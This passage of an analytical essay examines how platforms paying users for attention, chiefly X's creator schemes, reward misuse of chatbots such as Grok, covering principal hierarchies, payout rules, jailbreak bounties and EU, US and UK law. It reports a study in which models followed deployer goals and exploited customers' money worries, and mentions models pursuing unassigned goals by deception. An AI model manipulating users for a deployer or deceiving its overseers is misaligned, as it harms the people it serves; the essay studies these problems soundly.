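Developers also train models to handle conflicting instructions, which makes the model an agent with several principals. *Understanding Principals*, a chapter of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, names Anthropic, operators and users as Claude's three principals and gives Anthropic the highest authority. OpenAI's ranking, which it calls the chain of command, puts OpenAI first, then the deployer, then the user. Askell and Carlsmith describe the constitution as the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. It covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

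A ranking helps when two messages conflict. If the platform tells the chatbot never to insult anyone and a user demands an insult, the chatbot should follow the platform. In the invented case, though, the platform's written instructions are consistent with the developer's rules. The conflict comes from the payout, which the user receives outside the conversation, where the model usually can't see it.

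A model that ranked instructions perfectly would treat the request for a toast as coming from the user, who has the least authority. It would still have to decide whether the toast is a joke or an attack on a real person, which it can't tell from the ranking.

Ranking also gives a deployer's written goals considerable force, even against the user's interests. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions between two options, such as an airline customer's choice between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The researchers first asked each model for its recommendation 20 times and kept only the decisions on which it clearly favored one option. They then wrote company instructions telling the model to get the customer to choose the other option.

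The nine open-source models together steered customers toward the company's option in 13.9% of replies without the goal and 54.1% with it. Fourteen of the 15 models followed the goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to support it. After one customer mentioned that money was extremely tight, a model recommended the $150 voucher for that reason.

The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. The older GPT-4.1-mini did so in 66.9% and GPT-5.4-mini in 31.3%. So a developer can apparently train a model to resist this kind of pressure from a deployer. But the study used invented customers who each sent a single message. It also tested written instructions, and training a model to resist those doesn't stop a deployer from paying users.

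### Would it help to tell the model about the money?

One remedy is to put the payout rules in the model's instructions. Askell and Carlsmith's exercise, in which the model imagines 1,000 people sending the same message, works better if the model knows who is likely to be asking.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a toast in the voice of a hateful colleague, and ten of them want to humiliate a real person. If a payout scheme attracts another 200 people with that aim, their share of users making the request rises from 1% to 17.5%. A model with information about the scheme would have good reason to be more careful, perhaps by checking with users whether the toast is about a real person. But the 990 people who don't want to humiliate a real person would also face more questions and refusals.

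The notice could backfire if the model took it as a sign that the deployer wants popular posts. xAI blamed an instruction to "keep it engaging" for part of Grok's behavior in July 2025. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version in which the company's instructions offered the model 100 points if the customer chose the company's option. The nine open-source models then pushed that option in 69.3% of replies, up from 54.1%. The instructions also told the model to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared, so the points, the extra reasoning or both could explain the increase.

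The points were a reward for the model, whereas a notice about payouts would describe a reward for the user. A developer could test such a notice by sending a model the same requests with and without it, then counting how many forbidden and harmless requests the model refuses. The developer could also compare a neutral description of the scheme with a warning that users may profit from forbidden outputs. The warning seems less likely to encourage the model to chase views.

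A notice is most likely to help with borderline requests, where the right answer depends on the requester's purpose. It would help less with requests the model should refuse no matter who asks, because refusing those depends on how well the model recognizes them. A deployer that profits from the borderline posts may not want to include a notice. The developer could write one instead, but only if it knew about the scheme.

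### One company as developer and deployer

If the platform and the developer merged, the company setting the payout would bear the developer's $8 of harm from each post, which comes from damage to the model's reputation, as well as the platform's $3. In the example with 1,000 users, its most profitable payout would fall from $8.50 to $4.50, and the number of cruel posts would fall from 425 to 225. Some misuse would remain because the victims would still bear $19 of the harm from each post.

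A merged company also has all the records and controls it needs to match requests to payouts, retrain the model when users find a trick, and cancel the earnings of people who use the trick. It has no outside developer to mislead about how carefully it checks.

But a merger also removes an outside check. A separate developer can threaten to withdraw its model, whereas a safety team inside the company has to persuade managers who are also responsible for revenue. Leaked documents on scam ads described a limit on how much revenue Meta's enforcement teams could cost the company. xAI's owner himself had complained about restrictions on Grok's image tools. When the developer and deployer are the same company, training a model to put the developer first gives little protection against that company's own pursuit of revenue.

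OpenAI, which trains its models and also runs ChatGPT, has written that it intends to optimize the model's responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. This commitment is useful because it rules out one way a deployer might damage a model's behavior. But it covers only what the model writes, so a company could keep to it while paying users for popular posts. It also protects the user, who in cases like the teacher's is the one benefiting from the misuse.

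### Aligned for whom?

So far, "aligned" has meant that a model usually acts as its developer intends. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment always depends on whose goals one has in mind, so a model can be well aligned for one party and badly aligned for another. He thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a model is aligned in general, and suggests asking instead whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

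LaCroix distinguishes three sources of misalignment. The system's formal objective may be a poor stand-in for what people want, people may be unable to observe or check what the system does, and the people it affects may want different things. Predictive policing involves all three. Police departments want less crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers patrolled before. It sends more officers to the same areas, where they make more arrests. Residents of those areas have little chance to inspect or correct the software.

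He also divides people into "shareholders", who make, deploy, regulate or use a system, and "stakeholders", who are affected by it. The groups can overlap, but he expects the most serious problems where they don't. In the invented case, the developer, the platform and the user are all shareholders, though they disagree, while the teacher is only a stakeholder. When the chatbot writes the four nasty lines, it serves the user and the platform's advertising business but fails the developer and the teacher.

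LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a governance problem, because better training can't settle whose interests should count. For payouts, that means looking at who sets the rates and who can challenge them.

LaCroix's account is hard to use for judging misuse. Nearly every harmful output suits somebody, so a deployer could always describe its model as aligned with its customers. The developer's rules and the law give a firmer standard, even though the developer's view is only one among several. LaCroix treats alignment as a negotiation between parties, but he doesn't provide a way to weigh a teacher's humiliation against a platform's income.

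He also points out that a model gets its objectives from the people who build it, whereas the agents in economic theory, such as employees, have their own values before anyone hires them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) raises a related objection about AI systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision. The usual economic tools for controlling agents are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and these may not work on systems that make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and on a huge scale.

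Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the opposite view in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They argue that economists already have tools for dealing with agents who hide information and want something different from their principals. They focus on systems in which one AI model assigns tasks to others. The models doing the tasks have information that the supervising model lacks, and experiments have found models pursuing goals nobody gave them, sometimes by deception.

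Their main illustration is a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one-third to two-thirds. The owner earns $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if not. Without a bonus, the miner shirks and the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for finding gold, the miner works hard and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying it. The bonus works because the miner wants money. It is much less clear what a developer could offer a model that it would want in the same way. The 100 points in Jiang and colleagues' experiment may have worked only as a more emphatic instruction.

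The analysis of payouts doesn't depend on whether the model has goals of its own. In the threshold condition, the agent is the user, who can spend the money and decide whether another attempt is worth the risk. The model affects this condition through its probability of answering a forbidden request, which one can measure without settling the question of goals.

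## Which payment rules reduce the reward for misuse?

A deployer that writes its own payout rules can change most of the terms in the user's threshold condition. It can pay less for forbidden outputs, make attempts more expensive, or take more from the people it catches. A rule that cuts everyone's pay also hurts people who did nothing wrong, so a good rule lowers the value of forbidden outputs but not of honest work.

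In the invented case, the cruel toast earned $100 and the mild one $1. If the platform halved its rate per view, they would earn $50 and 50 cents. The cruel toast would still earn 100 times as much as the mild one, and someone who posted only mild toasts would lose half their income.

To do better, the platform has to distinguish cruel toasts from mild ones. Suppose its reviewers stop payment on 90% of cruel toasts and, by mistake, on 1% of mild ones. A cruel toast then earns $10 on average and a mild one 99 cents. The reviewers would have to catch just over 99% of cruel toasts for a cruel toast to earn less on average than a mild one.

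Catching 90% may still be enough if the model usually refuses. In the earlier example, each attempt cost 10 cents and 1% succeeded, so a success cost $10 on average. Probing would therefore no longer make a profit, although copying a working trick still would.

### Stopping the pay but leaving the post

X changed its payment rules repeatedly in 2026. On March 3, days after the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, X announced that it would suspend users from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without a label, and permanently after a second violation. 404 Media (2026) described one such video of missiles hitting the ground near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem. Users had shared it thousands of times, and the account that posted it was eligible for payouts.

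X said it would find violations through Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, and through metadata or other traces left by AI tools. The rule applied only to payment, so the videos could stay online.

This rule does fairly well on the test, because real footage and labeled AI videos can still earn money. It is weaker at catching people who break it. 404 Media pointed out that watermarks are trivial to remove, and a Community Note may arrive after most people have watched the video. Because the video stays up, its maker also keeps any followers it attracted, who may bring in money once the suspension ends. But a creator whom X wrongly accuses loses income and can still reach an audience.

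In April, X cut payments to accounts that posted clickbait. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) noted that X had not publicly defined clickbait. It was also unclear whether X would cut pay for single posts or whole accounts, and whether creators could appeal. A vague rule can make careful creators avoid lively but accurate headlines, while people with little to lose keep posting clickbait. TechRepublic also argued that X was punishing behavior its payment scheme had encouraged by requiring millions of impressions to qualify.

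Several changes dealt with copying. In April, X began sending part of the revenue from copied posts to their original authors, according to MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts*. In May, it started giving original creators all the impressions from posts that large accounts had reuploaded automatically, PetaPixel's *X is Cracking Down on Accounts That Rip Off the Work of* (2026) reported. By July, the rule also covered copies with added watermarks or introductions. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in one payout cycle, according to Hutchinson's *X updates its engagement bait detection* (2026).

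Redirecting the money works well against theft, since it takes income from the copier and gives it to the person who did the work. But it could increase the reward for misuse when the original post is a forbidden output. Suppose ten accounts copy the insults about the teacher, and each copy draws 50,000 views. At 50 cents per 1,000 views, the copies earn $250. If the platform credits those views to the first user, that user's income rises from $100 to $350. A deployer therefore needs to check whether the original deserves payment before redirecting the copies' earnings.

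The July rules also targeted people who ask for engagement, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. Three violations meant removal from revenue sharing and a referral for possible suspension from X. X used Grok to look for violations. It removed nearly 4,000 accounts from revenue sharing in one day, according to the news site Business Today. A rule with a fixed count is easier to follow than a ban on clickbait, but people can also learn from it that they can safely ask for engagement twice.

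X used a harsher penalty against automated replies. According to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, it removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to write replies, and some spammers had used Grok. Removing an account stops both its payouts and its posts, so a mistake harms an honest user much more.

X's managers did not fully agree on how to fix the scheme. Bier planned to give more weight to views from a creator's own country, which would have made it less profitable for people abroad to post about American politics. Indicator reported that Elon Musk paused that plan in March. Around the start of July, Bier shared internal data, which Indicator took as confirmation that X's highest-paid creators were bad for the platform.

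### What X pays for now

X closed its revenue-sharing scheme to new members on August 7 and ended it a month later. Allegra Jacchia, X's head of creators, said the incentives had become "misaligned" because some people were reusing others' work to earn payouts (Pavithran, *Elon Musk’s X Ends Creator Revenue Sharing*). Existing members could apply for the replacement, Original Content Rewards, from September 8.

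The new scheme pays for views by Premium subscribers in their home feeds. X's help page, *Original Content Rewards Program*, states that a view counts only if at least half of the post is visible, and that each account counts only once per post. To apply, a creator needs a subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-feed impressions from verified users in the past 90 days. Replies don't count toward that total. X reviews every application, and it bars people whose payments it had paused for breaking the old scheme's rules.

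Under X's payment terms, a post earns nothing if it is sexually explicit, misleading or "potentially harmful to viewers", or if it carries a Community Note that users have rated helpful. The word "viewers" leaves out people like the teacher, who may never see the post. But X also forbids abusive content in connection with the program and requires posts to follow its general terms, which, according to CryptoRank, now list jailbreaking as a form of misuse. If X noticed that a user had tricked Grok into insulting the teacher, that user would probably be ineligible for payment.

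The rules are less clear about AI content that breaks no other rule. The only term that mentions AI by name is the 90-day suspension for unlabeled war videos, which X carried over. Another term excludes anything "created or posted using automated means". Read literally, that could cover every picture Grok makes, but X may have aimed it only at bots. X evidently doesn't object to AI work in general, since in August it offered $175,000 for versions of the *Odyssey* made with Grok (Hutchinson, 2026, *X offers $175K for Grok-generated versions of The Odyssey*).

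The ban on copying does not clearly cover copying a jailbreak. Two users could send Grok the same successful request with photographs of different people and get two new pictures. Neither picture copies an existing post, so a reviewer checking only for originality might approve both, even though both came from misuse.

### Is the new scheme working?

There is little evidence so far on which payment rules reduce the reward for misuse. In *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned*, Eva Roytburg of Fortune (2026) interviewed Robby Lefkowitz, who runs a provocative account about dating called Murray Hill Guy. Roytburg reported that X had paid him just under $80,000 since 2024, typically $3,000 to $10,000 a month. In August he attached a stranger's photograph to a dating story that he later admitted was invented. X approved him for the new program on its first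 day.

His approval shows that the application process did not screen out a well-known provocateur, but his provocative posts may now earn less, since X judges posts separately from accounts. He also told Roytburg that he stood by about 80% of what he posted, so X may be paying him mainly for his other posts. His case involves no AI model, but it resembles the teacher's because a popular post harmed a stranger.

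X would not tell Digiday what kind of content it hoped to discourage (*X creates a new revenue model for creators*), so it is hard to say what success would look like.

Some changes have made the program easier to enter. In August, someone whose appeal failed had to wait 90 days before applying again. By November the wait was 42 days, according to *X Original Content Rewards* (Akdogan, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for managing X accounts. A shorter wait helps honest applicants whom X rejected by mistake, but it also lets rule-breakers reapply more often.

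X has since tried a bonus that does not depend on views. Social Media Today's *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (2026) describes an invitation-only pilot that pays creators for posting 15 original short videos on 15 different days within about a month. A cruel video that draws more viewers earns no larger bonus, so by the test for payment rules, this is better than paying by the view. But it rewards quantity, which is easy to produce with AI tools. X also moves participants more quickly into Original Content Rewards, which pays more for a larger audience.

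### Rewards for using Grok Bot

X's most direct payments for the use of its own AI began in September 2026. Grok Bot is an AI agent that can sign in to a person's other software and carry out tasks there. Its users can package what they have taught it as a template that anyone with the link can use. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot templates let users share skills and memories as a link* (2026) describes a template as a collection of skills, memories and plugins.

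*X launches Grok Bot rewards program to showcase AI utility* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X invites selected creators to share templates and may pay them when other people use the templates. Users therefore decide which templates are worth money. In its announcement, X described the aim as rewarding templates that "people find useful".

A template could be very useful to someone misusing the model, such as a spammer who wants one that writes hundreds of automatic replies a day. The announcement sets no separate condition about misuse, but other rules apply. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* incorporate the acceptable use policy in a customer's main agreement, and X's general terms prohibit jailbreaking. It is unclear whether X checks a template against these rules before paying for it.

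The check would matter more here than for a single post, because the maker of a template that helped people get forbidden outputs could earn money each time someone used it, without finding a new trick. A LoRA from a Civitai bounty can also be reused, but the bounty pays only once. X has one advantage over Civitai because the template runs on X's own service. The company could disable the template or stop the payments, and it can withdraw a creator's invitation. No published case shows anyone earning a reward from a harmful template.

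### Paying only above a threshold

A deployer can also pay creators only for income above a certain level. Suppose a platform pays half of whatever it earns from a creator beyond a threshold T. If it earns R, the payment is

½ × max(0, R − T)

The effect depends heavily on whether the platform applies the threshold to a month's income or to each post. The table compares three creators when T is $50.

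| Creator | Income for the platform in a month | Pay without a threshold | Monthly threshold | Threshold for each post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 posts at $2 | $100 | $75 | $0 |
| One big success | 1 post at $200 | $100 | $75 | $75 |
| Newcomer | 20 posts at $2 | $20 | $0 | $0 |

Paying only for posts that pass a threshold rewards big successes. If cruelty makes a big success more likely, this rule encourages users to be cruel and pays nothing for steady, honest work.

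A monthly threshold treats the first two creators alike, but it is not very good at deterring misuse either. If the newcomer adds a forbidden post that earns the platform $10, the threshold removes the $5 the newcomer would otherwise receive. If the post earns the platform $200, the newcomer's pay rises from nothing to $95, almost as much as the $100 increase without a threshold. The steady creator is already above $50 and gains as much from a forbidden post as without the threshold. So a monthly threshold discourages small-scale misuse by newcomers, but it also reduces honest newcomers' pay.

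These results assume the platform keeps its share at one-half. If it used the savings to raise the share for everyone above the threshold, large successes would earn more than before.

X's entry requirement creates a different problem. A creator with 490,000 qualifying impressions can't apply until they reach 500,000. Those last 10,000 impressions may be worth far more than any others because they can lead to months of payments, so a creator just short of the requirement has an unusually strong reason to post whatever will draw them. Payments that rise gradually from zero above a threshold avoid this jump.

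### Paying people to be open about AI

X's rule on war videos tries to get creators to disclose what they made with AI. Whether it succeeds depends on how much a label reduces a video's income. Let U be what the video earns without a label and L what it earns with one. Let p be the chance that X catches a missing label, and F the income the creator would lose during the suspension. A creator who cares only about money hides the use of AI when

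U − L > pF

Suppose an unlabeled video earns $100 and a labeled one earns $20, so hiding the label brings in an extra $80. If a creator who normally earns $350 in 90 days has a 20% chance of being caught and losing that income, the expected loss is $70, and hiding the label is still profitable. For a creator who earns $9,000 in 90 days, even a 1% chance of being caught would be enough to deter them, because the expected loss would be $90.

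The suspension therefore deters people with established incomes most and people with new accounts least. The platform can strengthen the deterrent by also canceling payment for the video. In the first case, this raises the expected loss by $20 to $90, which is more than the $80 gain.

A bonus for labeled videos could have the same effect. In the example, a bonus above $10 would make disclosure more profitable than hiding. But people could collect it by making many labeled videos with little effort, or by labeling work they had made without AI.

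Labels can also hurt honest creators. If viewers avoid anything marked as AI, someone who openly used AI to restore old footage might lose part of their audience. Labeling could still be worthwhile for war videos, where viewers badly need to know what is real.

Disclosure helps much less with other kinds of misuse. A label makes a fake video less valuable because the video depends on people believing it. Insults don't depend on belief, so the chatbot's four nasty lines about the teacher would hurt her just as much with a notice that AI had written them, and readers might share them just as widely.

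### Limiting what an attempt can earn

Deployers can cap the payment for each post. In the example with 10-cent attempts, a cap of $9 would make probing unprofitable. At 50 cents per 1,000 views, the cap would not change the pay for posts with fewer than 18,000 views.

An honest post with 200,000 views would lose $91, however, so the cap fails the test for the most popular work. Users could also get around the cap by splitting a long insult into four posts, which together could earn $36. The cap also wouldn't discourage someone who had copied a working trick.

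A cap on refused requests would be better targeted. Suppose a user stops earning for the rest of the month after the model refuses three requests. A user whose attempts at misuse succeed 1% of the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding before the third refusal. If the model wrongly refuses 1% of honest requests, an honest user who sends 20 has about a 0.1% chance of losing pay.

That calculation treats mistakes as independent, and they probably aren't. A journalist who asks about wars or sexual violence every day might get many more wrongful refusals than someone who writes jokes. A cheater could also do all the probing from a free account, then use the successful request once from an account that earns money. To catch this, the deployer would need to look for the same request appearing in different accounts, or add up refusals across accounts that share a payment card or verified identity.

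### Checking before payment and taking money back

Review before payment works best when the deployer can concentrate on the posts that earn the most. A careful check that costs $2 is a small expense for a post that earns $100, but makes little sense for one that earns $1. Users may respond by keeping each post's earnings just below the level that triggers a check, so the deployer would also need to check some lower-earning posts at random.

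The reviewer has to see the request as well as the result. A picture of a smiling woman might look harmless unless the reviewer knows that the user asked for a stranger's clothes to be changed. A user can also put the forbidden output where it earns no money. Akdogan notes that replies on X can still help people gain followers even though X no longer pays for them. Someone could use cruel replies to build an audience and then earn money from ordinary posts, and a review of only the paid posts would find nothing wrong.

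Review also makes honest work less rewarding when people can't predict the result. Contributors to Weibo's paid correction scheme complained about this. Clear reasons for each rejection and a quick appeal would help, though cheats would also learn from them what the reviewers look for.

If the deployer discovers misuse after paying, it can try to take the money back, which is known as clawback. Unlike payment in arrears, clawback doesn't make honest users wait for their earnings. But people who misuse the model can withdraw their money and disappear. Suppose the deployer pays $20 per post, later discovers half of all misuse, and recovers the money in half of those cases. The average payout for misuse falls only to $15. If the deployer had held the payment until its checks were complete, the average would be $10.

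To reduce that $15 to zero, the deployer would have to take back $80 in each successful recovery, four times what it had paid. It could deduct the money from future earnings, but only if the user stayed. Identity checks, which X already requires, make it harder for someone to leave a debt behind and join again. But Indicator has reported on people who buy and sell accounts that are already earning money, and a buyer could end up paying for the seller's misuse.

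X's rules for the new program describe suspensions and posts that don't count toward payouts, but no way of recovering money X has already paid. A deployer that did recover payouts would need to guard against false complaints, which a rival could file to cost a creator money. Two friends could also exploit a rule that gave the recovered money to the person in the post, even though such a rule seems fair. One could post insults about the other, who would then complain and collect the payout for both of them.

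Preventing misuse is better than any of these methods when a program outside the model can enforce the rule, as in the contest with the simulated bank. Payment rules matter most for outputs that require judgment.

### Paying for private reports

Bug bounties also reward people for getting past a model's refusals, but in private. OpenAI's Bio Bounty pays for jailbreaks that get its models to help with dangerous biology, and in July 2026 the company raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. In the 2025 version, people had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. The main prize was for the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. Anthropic has run a similar program for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests. It began with invited testers and offered up to $15,000 in 2024, then up to $25,000 in 2025.

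The table compares OpenAI's bounty, as it ran in 2025, with X's two schemes.

| | Original Content Rewards | Grok Bot templates | OpenAI's bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Subscribers whom X approves | Creators whom X invites | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |
| What earns money | Views by subscribers | Other people's use of a template | A jailbreak that passes the test |
| Who sees the output | The public | People who use the template | The tester and OpenAI |
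| Whether copies earn | Copied posts don't, but new posts made with an old trick might | Each use of a template may | Only the first success wins the main prize |

A private bounty gives the person who found a weakness another way to earn money, without lowering the amount that a forbidden output can earn on a platform. Suppose someone could make $100 by publishing the insults about the teacher or $150 by reporting the trick privately, but not both. A person who wants only money will report it. Honest creators' pay stays the same, and if the developer fixes the weakness, nobody else can use it.

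A bounty works only if it covers the right kind of misuse. OpenAI's program concerns biology, so a way to get insults from a chatbot would earn nothing. A deployer that pays for attention could offer smaller bounties for the everyday tricks its users find. These bounties would have to be large enough to compete with its own payouts for misuse, which gives it another reason to keep those payouts low.

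Critics argue that some bug bounties pay too little and reveal too little. For example, if 200 people each spent 40 hours on a $50,000 prize that only one could win, they would earn an average of $6.25 an hour, and all but one would earn nothing. Smaller payments for partial results would make it more worthwhile to report a weakness, although people might then split one discovery into several reports.

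The second complaint is harder to resolve. Confidentiality keeps a working jailbreak away from people who would copy it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company fixed the problem. A company could publish how many valid reports it received, how much it paid and how long the repairs took, then release details of the jailbreaks once they no longer worked. Testers would get some public credit, which may matter to them as much as the money, and other developers could check their own models for the same weakness.

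## Who is legally answerable when payouts reward misuse?

A deployer that earns money from misuse may not adopt better payment rules unless a law gives it a reason. A law could hold the deployer responsible for how it pays users or for what its model produces, but many laws punish only the person who requested or published the output. The table shows what the main laws in Europe and the United States cover.

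| Law | Payout | Output | User | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Probably, as a risk to assess | Yes, as a risk to assess | No | Grok case open, no decision |
| EU AI Act | Only indirectly | Sexual images, through a ban on the systems | Only some users | Ban in force since December 2 |
| US Take It Down Act | Only a convicted user's earnings | Platforms must remove intimate images on request | Yes, for publishing them | In force |
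| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, as part of the business model | Yes, if illegal | No | Case against X open, no findings |

### The Digital Services Act and payments

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to dignity, privacy and mental well-being. A large volume of insults about teachers could therefore fall under these duties even if each insult were legal.

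The Act requires platforms to consider, among other things, their recommender systems, advertising systems and terms of use. It does not name payments to creators, but a payout formula is part of how a service functions, so the duty very probably covers it. There is also a close precedent. In 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching and liking videos. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand. TikTok withdrew the rewards and made a binding commitment not to restore them in the EU. That program paid viewers and the concern was addiction, but the same reasoning should apply to paying people who post.

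The European Commission opened its case on Grok on January 26, 2026, after Grok had posted millions of sexualized images. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform, and whether X sent it a special risk report before adding them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's recommender systems, which affect payouts because they help determine which posts get the views that earn money. The announcement did not mention the payouts.

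The case was still open in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had produced three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. If X left Grok out, it seems unlikely to have examined whether its payments encouraged people to misuse the chatbot.

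The EU fined X €120 million under the DSA in late 2025, for matters other than Grok. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department supports the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Part of the fine was for denying researchers access to public data. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X refused to give his organization, AlgorithmWatch, data for a study of tools that undress people. X said the application had not shown a link to systemic risks in the EU. Without better access, outsiders can't check how much people earn from misuse.

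The Commission has been willing to apply the duty to parts of a platform that make money. On December 3, 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. Meta can still respond. If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

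### The AI Act's ban on undressing people

The AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The platform in the invented case could be both if it put its own brand on the licensed chatbot.

An amendment to the AI Act adopted in July 2026 banned, from December 2, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the separate tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"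 and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making the material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

Providers' safeguards must allow for foreseeable misuse, and a company that pays for attention has more reason to foresee it. A regulator could therefore cite a payout formula, though legal in itself, as evidence that the company should have expected people to probe the model. A deployer that is a separate company from the provider and pays by the view could argue that it never used the system for the purpose of making sexual images. Someone who used a model to fill a bounty for such an image couldn't argue that, and the earnings would make it harder to call the use personal.

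The ban doesn't cover insults. It also excludes edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts, so it may not cover many of the pictures Grok made of people in swimwear.

Other parts of the Act require disclosure. Deployers must label deepfakes, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that this duty kept its start date of August 2, 2026. Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated output, and those with older systems had until December 2 to comply. These marks could help a platform enforce payment rules such as X's suspension for unlabeled war videos, at least against people who don't remove the marks.

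### Section 230 and the money in *Gonzalez v. Google*

In the United States, a person who sues a platform over a harmful post usually has to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts an insult about a teacher, the teacher can sue the user but generally not the platform that displays it.

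A chatbot's reply may fall outside this protection. The statute counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it, and a company whose model wrote the four nasty lines is arguably at least partly responsible for them. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's material, and that Section 230 would not protect such content.

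The company could reply that the user supplied the idea and the model only carried it out. That argument is stronger if the user dictated the insult than if they asked for a toast. A platform that licenses its chatbot could also argue that the developer, a separate company, provided the words. Even if Section 230 didn't protect the company, the teacher would need a valid claim, and American law generally protects insults that don't assert false facts.

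Whether Section 230 protects a company from claims about its payouts is a separate question, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered in 2021. Islamic State attackers had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google, claiming that YouTube had recommended the group's videos and shared advertising revenue with it. The court held that Section 230 blocked most of the claims, but not those about revenue, because they concerned Google's payments rather than its role as a publisher of the videos.

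The revenue claims still failed. The family had not alleged how much money Google shared, so the court could not find that the payments gave the group substantial help. It also found no sign that Google intended to promote terrorism rather than make money.

In May 2023, the Supreme Court held unanimously in a related case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing services that the Islamic State, like everyone else, could use. It then set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment in *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230. The family had not asked the Court to review the revenue claims. Other judges can still adopt the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about payments, but they don't have to follow it.

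If they did, a victim would still have to show that paying the user was unlawful. *Taamneh* suggests this would be difficult if a formula paid everyone on the same terms and the deployer knew nothing about the post. It should be easier if the victim had complained and the deployer paid the user anyway.

### The Take It Down Act and the lawsuits over Grok

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't.

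A court must order anyone convicted under the Act to give up the proceeds of the crime, which would presumably include a payout. But the Act does not require a platform to give up its own advertising income from the image. Many of the swimwear pictures on X also fall outside the Act, because its definition of an intimate image broadly requires nudity or sexual conduct. And because Grok's account posted the pictures, a user could claim to have requested one without publishing it.

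State governments have relied on consumer protection law instead. On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and affiliated companies that operate X and Grok. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reported that Oregon accuses them of misrepresenting Grok's safety features and failing to disclose known risks. Such claims may avoid Section 230 because they concern the companies' own statements and product. But they target Grok's output and the companies' promises about it, not the payments to creators.

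xAI replied that people who tried to make this material had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It had already taken that position in court in July, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, noted that this was the company's first such case and that it faced other suits arguing the opposite.

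Suing users could raise the expected penalty in the threshold condition, but only slightly if lawsuits are rare. If a company sued one in every 100,000 people who misused its model and won $1 million each time, the average penalty would be $10 per person. Most users couldn't pay $1 million, so the real figure would be lower. The company may also be at fault, along with the user, if it made misuse too easy or paid for it.

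### Ofcom's investigation in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act comes closest to mentioning such payouts explicitly. Section 9 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content on their services, including how their design and business model could raise or lower that risk. A scheme that pays users for attention is part of a platform's business model, so an adequate assessment should cover the scheme.

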